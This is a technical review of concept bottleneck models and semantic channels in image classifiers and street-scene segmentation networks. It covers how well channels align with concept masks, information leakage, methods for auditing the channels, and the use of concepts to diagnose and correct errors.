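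For street scenes, Losch and colleagues used their own small set of part masks, called Cityscapes-Parts. The first version, described in their short paper, had 11 coarsely annotated images and 38 concepts. The 2021 version has 40 concepts and 100 densely annotated images, chosen at random from outside the Cityscapes test set. *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (Losch, 2024) includes a public link to the annotations.

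The 40 concepts include a person's head, torso, arm and leg; a vehicle's wheel, window, headlight and mirror; and a building's wall, window, door and roof. They also include some that are missing from the SSB's concept list, such as the face of a traffic sign, the lamp and case of a traffic light, tree trunks and kerbs. All but three concepts appear in more than ten images.

These masks can be used to check only part of the SSB because, by a rough count, only 30 of its 70 channels have a direct counterpart among the 40 concepts. None of the 11 materials is labelled, and the vehicle labels don't distinguish a car's wheel from a bus's wheel. A brick channel can get a good score by matching "building wall", but that score would not show whether it can tell brick from plaster.

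### How much supervision improves alignment

Losch and colleagues measured AUiC for the SSBs and the unmodified layers of PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, using Cityscapes-Parts, the 19 Cityscapes classes and 729 Broden concepts. The SSBs scored higher at every depth and on every set of masks. On Broden, AUiC rose from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 in the late layers. In Losch and colleagues' earlier test with 11 images, PSPNet's AUiC on street-scene parts rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3, both after block 4 and after the pyramid module.

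The improvement is also visible in the maps. For MS-OCRNet, Losch and colleagues gave each of the 20 best-aligned channels a colour and coloured every position by its strongest channel. The unmodified layers produced a patchwork that only vaguely followed the outlines of buildings and cars. The map from the SSB after stage 4 was only slightly more coherent, but the one from the SSB after stage 5 had separate regions for car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos. These maps show each layer at its best, since they leave out the other 50 SSB channels.

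Late layers are also where the bottleneck lowered task mIoU most, so a designer may have to accept lower accuracy to get clearer maps.

Stability hardly changed. These values are averages over the sets of masks:

| Layer | After stage 3 | After stage 4 | After the pyramid module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Simple bottleneck | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| SSB | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

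The simple bottleneck was less stable than the unmodified layer at all three depths, so having fewer channels doesn't by itself make them more consistent. The SSB was slightly more stable after stages 3 and 4 but not after the pyramid module. With a softmax, the SSB's stability was 0.20, but its AUiC was only 0.07. So most SSB channels match a concept only near a well-chosen cut-off. An engineer who views their maps without a cut-off will also see many weaker responses to other things.

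### How good is an AUiC of 0.2?

Alignment scores make channels seem to match their concepts better than they do, because the background usually contributes nearly 0.5 out of a possible 1. If the background IoU is close to 1, a channel with score $m_k$ has an IoU of about $2m_k - 1$ with the concept itself. The hair channel scores 0.55, so its IoU with hair is only about 0.10. If its active region were as large as the hair mask, only about 18% of the hair pixels would be active, and about 82% of the active pixels would show something else.

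The same conversion works for AUiC. Each channel's IoU is at least $2m_k - 1$, so AUiC can't exceed the mean IoU between the channels and their best-matching concepts. For small concepts, the two are nearly equal. The rise on Broden thus means the average overlap rose from under 5% to about 20%, or somewhat more if many channels match large concepts. That is a large relative gain, but the typical channel is still far from outlining its concept.

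Some channels match a concept well without concept training. Zhou and colleagues found channels for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25 in ordinary scene classifiers. Whole objects are easier to outline than eyebrows or headlights, so comparing these scores with the SSB's is a little unfair to the SSB. Still, the comparison suggests that supervision mainly improves the average channel, and that the best ordinary channels may be as good as supervised ones.

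AUiC can't show whether training a wheel channel gave a better wheel detector than the host already had, because it averages over all the channels in a layer. Suppose 70 of the 4,096 channels after PSPNet's pyramid module had an excellent score of 0.9 and the rest had 0.5. The AUiC would be 2 × (70 × 0.4)/4,096, or about 0.014, which is worse than any SSB result. This penalty is sensible if someone has to read the whole layer, but judging the wheel detector would require comparing the trained channel with the host's best single channel for wheels.

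The Broden result may also be too favourable to the SSB, because the SSB learned its concepts from Broden+, which shares its source collections with Broden. Cityscapes-Parts is a better test of the channels on road scenes. The best evidence there would be a table showing each channel's alignment mIoU and plain IoU for the concept it was trained on, along with any other concept that fits better. This table would reveal the arm channel that matches "torso", which AUiC counts as a success.

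### What overlap leaves out

Another measure of location is CTS, the grounding score that Yan and colleagues used for image classifiers. It depends only on the strongest point of a map, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the map extends beyond the concept's outline. The energy pointing game, which Alshami and colleagues use, measures the share of positive evidence that falls inside the mask, so it needs no cut-off.

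None of these measures can show whether the later layers use a channel as its name suggests, so Freiesleben's objection to Network Dissection applies to them too. AUiC depends only on the activation maps, so it would stay the same if the later layers did not use the wheel channel, or if they used its weak responses to recognise traffic signs. Testing this requires changing the channels and seeing which predictions change, as Losch later did.

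## Checking what the named channels rely on and what else they carry

A concept channel can be right about almost every image and still mislead the person reading it. It may respond to something that usually appears beside the concept, or it may respond to the concept itself but also pass on other information about the final answer. Detecting either fault takes tests other than concept accuracy.

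### Correct concepts from the wrong region

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained concept bottlenecks on pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the answer. The labels recorded which cards were in the picture but not where they were. When the cards appeared in many combinations, usually 70% to 80% of the positive evidence that fell on the three cards was on the right one. With only 11 cards in six fixed hands, concept accuracy rose slightly, from 99.9% to 99.99%, but the evidence for most cards was in the wrong place. The two and the four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the network could predict both labels correctly without telling the cards apart.

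Street scenes have a similar problem, because a picture with a headlight nearly always has a bumper too. Masks help because the two parts cover different pixels.

A model can also give the right final answer when its concept scores rely on the wrong regions. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) take a photograph of a hummingbird and hide the regions that several concepts refer to. The scores for some of those concepts went up, and two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

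### Extra information in a correct score

Suppose a wheel channel gives 4 for every car wheel and 6 for every bus wheel, and anything above 2 counts as "wheel". Its yes-or-no answers are perfect, but the later layers can also use the size of the score to tell cars from buses. This is called leakage, and training often encourages it because the extra information improves the final answer.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts records this. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

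Accuracy may not reveal this. Parisini and colleagues compared two classifiers of computer-generated shapes that differed in how strongly training enforced the concepts. Both predicted every concept and class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one classifier kept its accuracy, but the other lost 67 percentage points because its later layers had relied on the exact predicted scores.

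Researchers found these faults soon after Koh and colleagues introduced their models. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used heat maps to show that accurate concept predictions can rest on unrelated parts of an image. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) then showed that soft concepts let the final classifier use information about other concepts or about the answer. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), they found leakage even when the concepts are trained before the classifier, as in an SSB. Havasi and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to concept lists that do not fully determine the answer, and proposed passing hard concepts to the classifier instead of soft ones.

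### How a linear layer leaks

An SSB computes its scores as $z = Wx + b$. With the layer after stage 4, $x$ holds the host's 1,024 channel values at one position and $W$ has 70 rows, one per concept. Suppose a later layer could use some other weighted sum of the host's channels, $a^{\mathsf T}x$. If $a$ is a combination of the rows of $W$, so that $a = W^{\mathsf T}u$ for some list of 70 numbers $u$, then

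$$a^{\mathsf T}x = u^{\mathsf T}Wx = u^{\mathsf T}(z - b).$$

The later layer can therefore recover this sum exactly from the concept scores. If the rows of $W$ are independent, such sums form a 70-dimensional space. The scores are a projection of the host's features onto that space, and the later layers can use any information the projection preserves, whatever the channels are called.

In an invented example with two host features, $r$ responds to tyres and $s$ responds to flat, reflective surfaces. The wheel score is $3r + s$, the rubber score is $3r - s$, and a score above 2 counts as "yes".

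| What the position shows | $r$ | $s$ | Wheel | Rubber | Wheel minus rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Traffic sign | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both channels are correct at all three positions, yet subtracting one from the other gives a perfect detector of traffic signs. With hard concepts, both channels would output "no" for the sign and for the wall, so the later layers could not distinguish the two.

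Freezing the SSB keeps the street-scene labels from pushing extra information into the scores, but some will be there anyway, because training a model to predict a concept from a score makes the score contain the concept without keeping other information out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that networks keep even useless information. In one set of artificial pictures, the concept scores of a standard concept bottleneck removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer.

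This account could explain why Losch and colleagues got almost the same pixel accuracy from 86 irrelevant concepts as from relevant ones. Tapli and colleagues found a similar result in linear image classifiers, where a vocabulary of Roman law terms worked about as well as random strings.

A proposition in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) partly supports this explanation. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using $d$ features, it can very probably still separate them using random concept vectors, provided there are on the order of $d$ of them. With only 86 concepts for 4,096 features, the explanation holds only if the information about the classes lies along relatively few directions, which would have to be measured. A direct test would be to fill $W$ with random numbers and retrain the later layers, repeating this for concept lists of different lengths. If random weights did as well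 as the trained concepts, the concepts would be contributing little to accuracy.

The softmax comparison may have a similar explanation. If the network had been recognising many things from weak scores on unrelated channels, squeezing those scores towards zero would account for the large drop in task mIoU. Results for each class would help test this, because the drop should be much larger for traffic signs and fences than for people, who have many concepts of their own. Taking the logarithm of the softmax values would also help test it, because that restores the differences between scores but not their overall level.

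### Testing where concepts respond

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues ran the same tests on six supervised concept bottlenecks. All six are image classifiers that learned their concepts from image-level labels. The researchers used masks only to score the classifiers.

Three of the models pass on soft concepts: the standard model of Koh and colleagues, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) of Almudévar and colleagues, and the concept embedding model (CEM), which describes each concept with 16 numbers instead of one. The other three pass on hard concepts, drawing yes-or-no values at random from the predicted probabilities and averaging the answers over 100 draws. Each result is an average over three training runs.

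| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Ordinary network | Soft models | Hard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

Concept accuracy was between 95% and 99% throughout, except for MCBM, which reached only 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part.

The energy pointing game (EPG) scores location. If $A^+_k(p)$ is the positive evidence for concept $k$ at pixel $p$, and $M_k(p)$ is 1 inside the concept's mask and 0 outside, then

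$$\text{EPG}_k = \frac{\sum_p M_k(p)\,A^+_k(p)}{\sum_p A^+_k(p)}.$$

A wheel concept with 6 units of evidence on the wheel, 2 on the door and 4 on the road scores 6/12, or 50%. Because these classifiers have no concept maps, Alshami and colleagues estimated the evidence in three ways. The last column of the next table gives the average share of a training image that a mask covers, which is roughly what an evenly spread map would score.

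| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient | Mask area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | about 12% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | about 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | about 5% |

On Pascal-Part, most of the maps were hardly better than evenly spread ones. The CUB scores look better, but the mask sizes listed for CUB are those of whole birds, so evidence for "black wing" that lies on the bird's head would probably count as correct.

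The maps may be part of the problem. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 usually gives a 7 by 7 grid, so one cell covers 2% of the picture, while a car's side mirror covers 0.47% on average. Even if all the evidence were in the right cell, the mirror could score at most about 23%. The three methods also give different rankings of the models, with an average correlation of only 0.10 on Pascal-Part. EPG therefore supports the conclusion that all six models locate parts poorly, but it is little help in choosing between them.

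The SUB test changes the image instead. It uses synthetic images of birds in which one attribute, such as wing colour, has been changed. $S^+$ is the share of images in which the model detects the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the share in which it correctly classifies the old attribute as absent. The six models scored 28% to 34% on $S^+$ and 50% to 61% on $S^-$.

The two scores of a model that ignored the picture and answered "yes" at random, at any fixed rate, would add up to 100% on average. The six models' totals were between 82% and 92%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the models had learned which attributes go with which species. The edited bird still looks like its species in every other way, so they predict the attribute it used to have. Training on CUB encourages this because its attribute labels are the same for every bird of a species.

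### Forty parts and 158 classes

PartImageNet is the clearest case of leakage in *CBM-Bench*. Its 40 concepts are parts such as "quadruped head", "fish fin" and "car side mirror", and many of its 158 classes have the same parts. For example, two species of quadruped both have a head, a body, feet and a tail. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true yes-or-no values of all 40 concepts, and it classified only about 12% of the pictures correctly.

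The hard models reached 9% to 10% accuracy, close to the maximum the concepts allow. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, with concepts that were about as accurate. So at least 59 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must come from something other than which parts are present.

Soft concepts can have a legitimate advantage, because an intermediate score can express uncertainty about a half-hidden tail. But that uncertainty can identify a species only if it varies between species, and then the score carries information beyond the named concept. An engineer who reads "head, body, feet, tail" in the bottleneck learns which parts are visible, but almost nothing about why the model chose that species.

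On CUB, where hard and soft models are about equally accurate, the concepts nearly determine the class. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on the true values of the dataset's 112 attributes, and it identified every species correctly. Pascal-Part lies in between, with hard models 10 to 31 points less accurate than soft ones, though some of that gap may exist because hard models are difficult to train.

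### Why the measured leakage looks small

Alshami and colleagues measured leakage with the concept-to-label leakage score (CTL), which Parisini and colleagues designed. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$, predicted score $\hat c_i$ and class $y$, it is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing a concept reduces it. A concept's score is therefore the extra information its prediction gives about the class, as a fraction of $H(y)$. The model's score is the average over its concepts.

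The hard models had almost no leakage. The soft models had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, but Alshami and colleagues suggest that their high concept accuracy kept it low. That seems hard to reconcile with a gain of 59 points, though the CTL's averaging across channels may explain it. If the 158 classes were equally common, $H(y)$ would be log₂ 158, or 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 channels leaked 0.1 bits, the CTL would be only 0.1/7.3 = 0.014. But if the channels leaked different information, the total would be 4 bits, enough to pick one class out of 16.

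CTL also misses information that appears only when channels are combined. In the traffic-sign example, suppose the lighting raises or lowers the wheel and rubber scores by the same large, random amount. Neither score alone would then be much use for identifying signs, but the difference between them would still identify every one. A low CTL is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't leak. CTL is more useful for comparing versions of a model. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, it had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost when true values replaced the concept scores.

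Purity, which checks whether each annotated concept has one clearly best-matching channel, was higher for the hard models on all three datasets. It converts the mismatch between a concept and a channel into an agreement score:

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + H(c \mid \hat c) + H(\hat c \mid c)}.$$

The two terms in the denominator are the uncertainty that remains about the concept when the channel is known, and about the channel when the concept is known. Purity therefore depends on how common a concept is. A concept present in 1% of the pictures has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so even an unrelated channel that is equally rare gets an agreement of 0.86. A perfect channel would score only 0.14 higher. For concepts present in half of the pictures, the gap would be 0.67. Purity is thus a fair way to compare models on one dataset, but not to compare datasets.

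Concept deletion measures how widely a model spreads its evidence across concepts. Alshami and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much each one affects the score of the correct class, set them to zero one after another, and averaged the accuracy over the deletions. A low value means that accuracy collapses after a few deletions. On CUB, the hard models scored 0.07 to 0.09, the standard soft model 0.10 and CEM 0.47. On Pascal-Part, the standard soft model (0.11) was as low as the best hard one, so hard concepts don't always concentrate the evidence more than soft ones. CEM was the exception to these low values on every dataset. It evidently stores information about the class redundantly, which fits an earlier result cited by Parisini and colleagues that CEM's accuracy on CUB stayed about the same with up to 90% of the concepts removed before training.

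### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy for an incomplete concept list is to add the missing concepts, which usually means more annotation. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A final classifier that is too simple has a similar effect. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when the classifier was linear but the correct rule was not. People often choose a linear classifier because its weights are easy to read, but it can make the concept scores harder to trust.

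Giving the concept loss more weight in training can also reduce leakage, up to a point. When Alshami and colleagues raised the weight from 0.001 to 1, leakage in the soft models fell steadily on PartImageNet but hardly changed on CUB. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage in soft models never reached zero and could rise again at very high weights.

Hard (yes-or-no) concepts remove the graded values that carry most of the leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that such models cannot leak if the final classifier learns from true concept values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) appears to disagree, describing leakage with hard concepts as weaker but still present. Forty yes-or-no values can hold 40 bits, far more than the 7.3 needed to identify a class, so there is room for leakage. Whether it occurs depends largely on how the classifier is trained. Training on true values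 does not expose the classifier to errors in the predicted concepts. If it trains on the predictions instead, it could learn to use those errors, for example if the wheel channel wrongly output "yes" for every traffic sign.

Hard concepts cause the 60-point drop on PartImageNet. The drop might be smaller in a segmentation network, where a hard concept is a whole map, because the outline of a head gives more information about a species than the mere presence of a head.

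Almudévar and colleagues keep soft concept scores but penalise any extra information they carry. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and they add random noise to every score. If a wheel channel gives 2.5 for cars and 3.5 for buses, the penalty pushes both towards 3, and the noise hides much of the remaining difference. They tested this by leaving some attributes out of the concept list and measuring how much the scores revealed about those attributes beyond what the listed concepts already did.

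| Dataset | Withheld information revealed, standard | With strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard | With strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty works perfectly on synthetic images, where accuracy falls as far as expected when the concepts carry little information about the answer. It removes much less leakage on photographs. In *CBM-Bench*, the same method still reached 72% accuracy on PartImageNet, so it must have leaked heavily at the setting used there.

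Another approach is to give the missing information its own unnamed channels. Mahinpei and colleagues built such a side channel in 2021, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest one as future work. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept lists are incomplete and that some leakage is then necessary for useful accuracy. On this view, the extra information should stay separate from the part of the representation that a person would correct. Training can encourage this separation with an added loss that measures the error in the final answer when the true concept values replace the predicted ones.

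With 22 concepts for CUB and 500 unnamed channels, this method reached 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. Both models predicted the named concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the two models, compared with 4.5 in two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the added loss, only 2.0 matched.

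This is good evidence that the side channel doesn't have to spoil the named concepts. It is weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the answer, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Measuring the share of each class score that comes from the unnamed channels would be a better check. The comparison with 47.6% may also make the result look better than it is. Parisini and colleagues reached 84% using the true concept values, apparently on the same set of 22 concepts. Much of the gap may therefore come from wrong concept predictions, which better concept training could reduce.

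### Leakage in mask-trained bottlenecks

None of the six models in *CBM-Bench* was trained on masks, so its results don't show how much an SSB or EA-CBM leaks. Masks should improve grounding, and EA-CBM usually does lower a concept's score when the concept's region is removed. But a mask marks only where a channel should be active. A wheel channel can still leak the type of vehicle by being slightly more active on bus wheels than on car wheels.

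The closest evidence comes from Ramachandram's bird classifier, which learned the location of body parts from single marked points and still showed strong signs of leakage. For SSBs, the irrelevant-concept control and the softmax comparison also suggest leakage, but neither measures it directly. An SSB also has far more room for leakage than these classifiers, since its 70 maps hold 567,000 numbers on a 90 by 90 grid.

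### A checklist for auditors

These checks apply to both classifiers and segmentation networks. Most need pictures that have labels for the concepts as well as the classes.

1. Train a model on the true concept values alone. For a segmentation network, this means giving the later layers human-made masks in place of the channels. If the real network is much more accurate, its scores carry more than the concepts.
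2. Compare each channel's map with the masks, and report what an evenly spread map would score. Use the channel's own map if it has one, because estimated maps can disagree.
3. Hide the concept's region, then a region of similar size elsewhere on the object. The concept's score should fall much more in the first case.
4. Find concepts that nearly always occur together, and test them on pictures that separate them, such as a wheel leaning against a wall. Edited pictures will do if real ones are scarce.
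5. Try to predict something that no concept names, such as traffic signs, from all the scores together. Then try to predict it from the true concept values. A large difference is leakage, including the kind that no single channel reveals.
6. Round the scores to yes or no, retrain the later layers, and compare the accuracy for each class. Large losses in classes without concepts of their own suggest that the network recognised them through leakage.
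7. Replace the concept weights with random numbers and retrain the later layers. If accuracy hardly changes, it is no evidence that the network needs the concepts.

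## Using the named channels to explain and correct errors

Engineers want named channels mainly for when a network makes a mistake. The channels should show what caused the mistake, and changing them should change the answer. Losch and colleagues tried this on their street-scene network, mostly with the 70 concepts placed after the pyramid module.

### Grouping the errors

At that depth, the network bases each label on the concept scores in a 3 by 3 block of grid positions. Losch and colleagues averaged the scores across each block, which leaves 70 numbers per prediction. They collected predictions from the 500 validation images and 20,000 coarsely labelled ones, and dropped isolated pixels and object borders, where the human labels are often wrong.

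They then grouped similar predictions with Ward's method. It starts with every prediction as its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters $A$ and $B$ with the smallest

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert^2,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of predictions in a cluster and $m_A$ their average. Suppose three clusters of ten predictions have average skin and foot scores of (4, 2), (4, 1) and (−1, −1). Merging the first two costs 5 × 1 = 5, and merging the first and third costs 5 × 34 = 170, so the first two merge. When everything has merged into one tree, Losch and colleagues work down from the top until they reach clusters of at most 150 predictions, at least 90% of which have the same outcome, such as "person, wrongly labelled as something else".

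To read a cluster, they express each channel in standard deviations from its average over the validation images. If "skin" averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a score of 4 is (4 + 2)/1.5 = 4 standard deviations above average. They then compare these values with those of the nearest cluster of correct predictions for the true class to see which concepts are too strong or too weak. One could instead calculate the smallest change to the 70 numbers that corrects the label, but the result might be a combination that no real image would produce.

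| | Person | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 36,326 | 169,116 | 39,240 |
| Error clusters with more than two predictions | 1,105 | 2,833 | 855 |
| Average predictions per cluster | 31.9 | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| Average images per cluster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last row is a little disappointing because a typical cluster is a few dozen pixels from a single picture, probably on a single object, so it doesn't reveal a recurring weakness. Losch therefore concentrates on large clusters that span several images in the later thesis.

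### Beacons, parked cars and a doorway

One cluster contains 41 pixels from three images, all on construction beacons that the network labelled "person". The network was very confident, with a margin (the difference between its two highest class probabilities) above 0.9. The skin channel was more than four standard deviations above its average, probably because of the beacons' colour, and the foot channel was high too. Losch adds that the concept list may have contributed to the error, since it has nothing specific to traffic signs, the correct class for beacons. In a similar case, the network labelled a person's shadow on the road "person", and the foot channel again responded strongly.

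In other clusters, evidence for the correct class was present, but evidence for something nearby outweighed it. In one cluster of 101 pixels from nine images, the network labelled people standing between cars as "car". The person channels were active at those pixels, but the car channels were more active. In the nearest correct cluster, both groups of channels were also active, but the person channels were more active.

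Sometimes the evidence was missing, mostly in dark or blurry areas. But the network also labelled a clearly visible person in a doorway as "building", and the channels for leg, torso and foot hardly responded. The network had probably lost the information before the bottleneck.

These diagnoses are useful because they point to different repairs. More training pictures of orange plastic might fix the skin channel, and sharper concept maps might help with the parked cars. Retraining the later layers would not fix the doorway error if the host network had already lost the information about the person.

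The diagnoses are still only plausible. Losch and colleagues chose the examples themselves and don't report how many errors fall into each group. They also didn't run the easy test of lowering the skin score on the beacons to see whether the label changed, so the high skin score might accompany the error rather than cause it.

### Removing concepts

To test whether the labels depend on the right groups of channels, Losch and colleagues set every positive score for the concepts of one class to zero, reran the later layers on all the validation images, and measured the IoU of several classes in percent. They report one set of values for the unaltered network.

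| Layer position | Concepts set to zero | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| After block 4 | Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| After block 4 | Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| After block 4 | Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| After block 4 | Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
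| After the pyramid module | Building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| After the pyramid module | Car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| After the pyramid module | Motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| After the pyramid module | Bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

Removing the building concepts after block 4 stops the network from segmenting buildings and barely affects cars. It also lowers the IoU for trucks from 81.1 to 67.5, and the network segments almost no walls, which have no concepts of their own. Removing the building concepts after the pyramid module still leaves buildings with an IoU of 25.5. The network may still recognise some of them from the other channels or from the negative scores, which the test leaves in place.

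Some classes depend on the channels of classes with similar parts. Removing the bicycle concepts lowers the motorbike score from 63.2 to 11.6, nearly as low as removing the motorbike concepts does. Losch and colleagues point to shared parts such as wheels and handlebars, but that doesn't explain why bicycles still score 72.0 without the motorbike concepts. Perhaps the bicycle channels respond to both vehicles and the motorbike channels add little for bicycles. Trucks depend on the car channels in the same way, so an engineer who checked only the two truck channels would miss most of the network's evidence for a truck.

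A raw score of zero doesn't mean "absent", so zero is an awkward replacement value. In his thesis, Losch instead sets each channel to its 5th percentile over the training data. The thesis's new test covers 11 classes and also removes related materials, such as brick and glass for buildings.

With the layer after the pyramid module, people, cars, buses, buildings and the sky lose all of their IoU when their own concepts are removed, and bicycles and trains lose 99%. Removing one class's concepts leaves most other classes with most of their IoU. Losch calls this close to a one-to-one match between concepts and classes. But roads keep 98% of their IoU without "crosswalk" and "stone", trucks keep 76% without the truck concepts, and removing the building concepts leaves the sky with only 14%.

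The match is much worse after stage 4. Removing the building concepts there also eliminates buses and trains and leaves bicycles with 15% of their IoU. Lowering "cloud", the only channel in the sky group, eliminates vegetation as well as sky and leaves traffic signs with 2% of their IoU. Either the later layers use the cloud channel for much more than clouds, or the test itself causes some of the damage, because the later layers never received a very low cloud score at every position during training.

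The removal method matters. In the 2019 test, removing the building concepts at about the same depth lowered the bicycle score by only 3.7 points. A fair control would lower the same number of unrelated channels by the same amount.

Even a clean result shows only that the later layers depend on a group of channels. Overlap with masks can't show this, and the result partly meets Freiesleben's condition that removing a concept should remove its role in the prediction. But a "building wall" channel that responded to any large flat surface would also pass the test, as would one whose usefulness came from leakage. Because the test removes up to 15 channels together, it also gives little evidence about whether any single channel is named correctly.

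### Estimating confidence

A car's vision system also needs to signal when its labels are unreliable. For each class, Losch and colleagues trained a small yes-or-no classifier on the concept scores in the 3 by 3 block. They used coarsely labelled images and left out the pixels that the network had misclassified. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, served as the confidence in that class.

When all validation pixels were ranked by confidence in the predicted class, the top 76.3% had an accuracy of 99%. The network gets between 94% and 95% of pixels right overall, so about one in five of the remaining pixels must be wrong. The ranking is therefore good at finding the pixels most likely to be wrong, but the network's own margin, which requires no named concepts, ranked the pixels slightly better.

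A concept-based estimate could still be useful if people could read the reasons for it, but the version that nearly matched the margin is hard to read because it has a hidden layer of 350 units, or about 221,000 weights per class. It might also miss the beacon errors, where the margin was above 0.9, because a classifier given strong skin and foot scores would probably be confident that the image showed a person.

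### Correcting concepts by hand

A concept bottleneck lets someone change a predicted concept value and see how the model's answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the true labels. For knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the average error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

Their bird classifier works with raw scores, which have no obvious value for "yes", so they used each channel's 95th percentile over the training data for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no". If those values are 3 and −6 for "black wing", correcting a mistaken "no" means setting the score to 3. They corrected all the wing colours together, since a person who can see the wing knows them all. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several such groups.

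Replacing predicted concept values with true ones can also make a model worse. One x-ray model was trained with very little weight on predicting concepts correctly, and its error rose slightly when its concepts were corrected. Corrections worked best when the final part of the model had learned from true concept values. The later layers of an SSB learn from predicted scores, so they may respond less well to corrections.

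In a segmentation network, the person would also have to say where the concept is wrong. Benou and Riklin Raviv do this in their image classifier by marking a region and adding a constant β to the concept's map inside it:

$$z_k(p) \leftarrow z_k(p) + \beta\,I(p),$$

where $I(p)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. In their one worked example, the classifier had mistaken a traffic light for a parking meter. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 around the lights corrected the answer. This shows that the edit works mechanically, but they already knew the right answer and chose two concepts linked to it.

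Choosing the new value is difficult for an SSB because a concept can cover very few positions. If wheels cover 1% of the positions in street scenes, the 95th percentile of even a perfect wheel channel comes from a position without a wheel. The new value should instead be the typical score at positions with a wheel, but finding that score requires masks on street scenes. Cityscapes-Parts has such masks for fewer than half of the 70 concepts.

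The concept list also limits which corrections an engineer can make. Lowering "skin" and "foot" for a construction beacon might stop the network from calling it a person, but there is no traffic-sign channel to raise. Losch's experiments don't show how well such corrections would work. Both the 2019 paper and the thesis mention adding evidence but report results only for removing it.

Nobody could make such corrections while a car is driving, so they would mainly be useful for tracing errors afterwards. As Yan and colleagues note, correcting a value doesn't by itself change the evidence that the concept predictor uses. The network would make the same mistake on the next beacon.

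### Do named concepts help people?

Koh and colleagues called for human studies, and two recent papers report them. In the larger one, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed the answers of 705 people. One group sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and another sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and saw at most six concepts. The percentages are correct answers:

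| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
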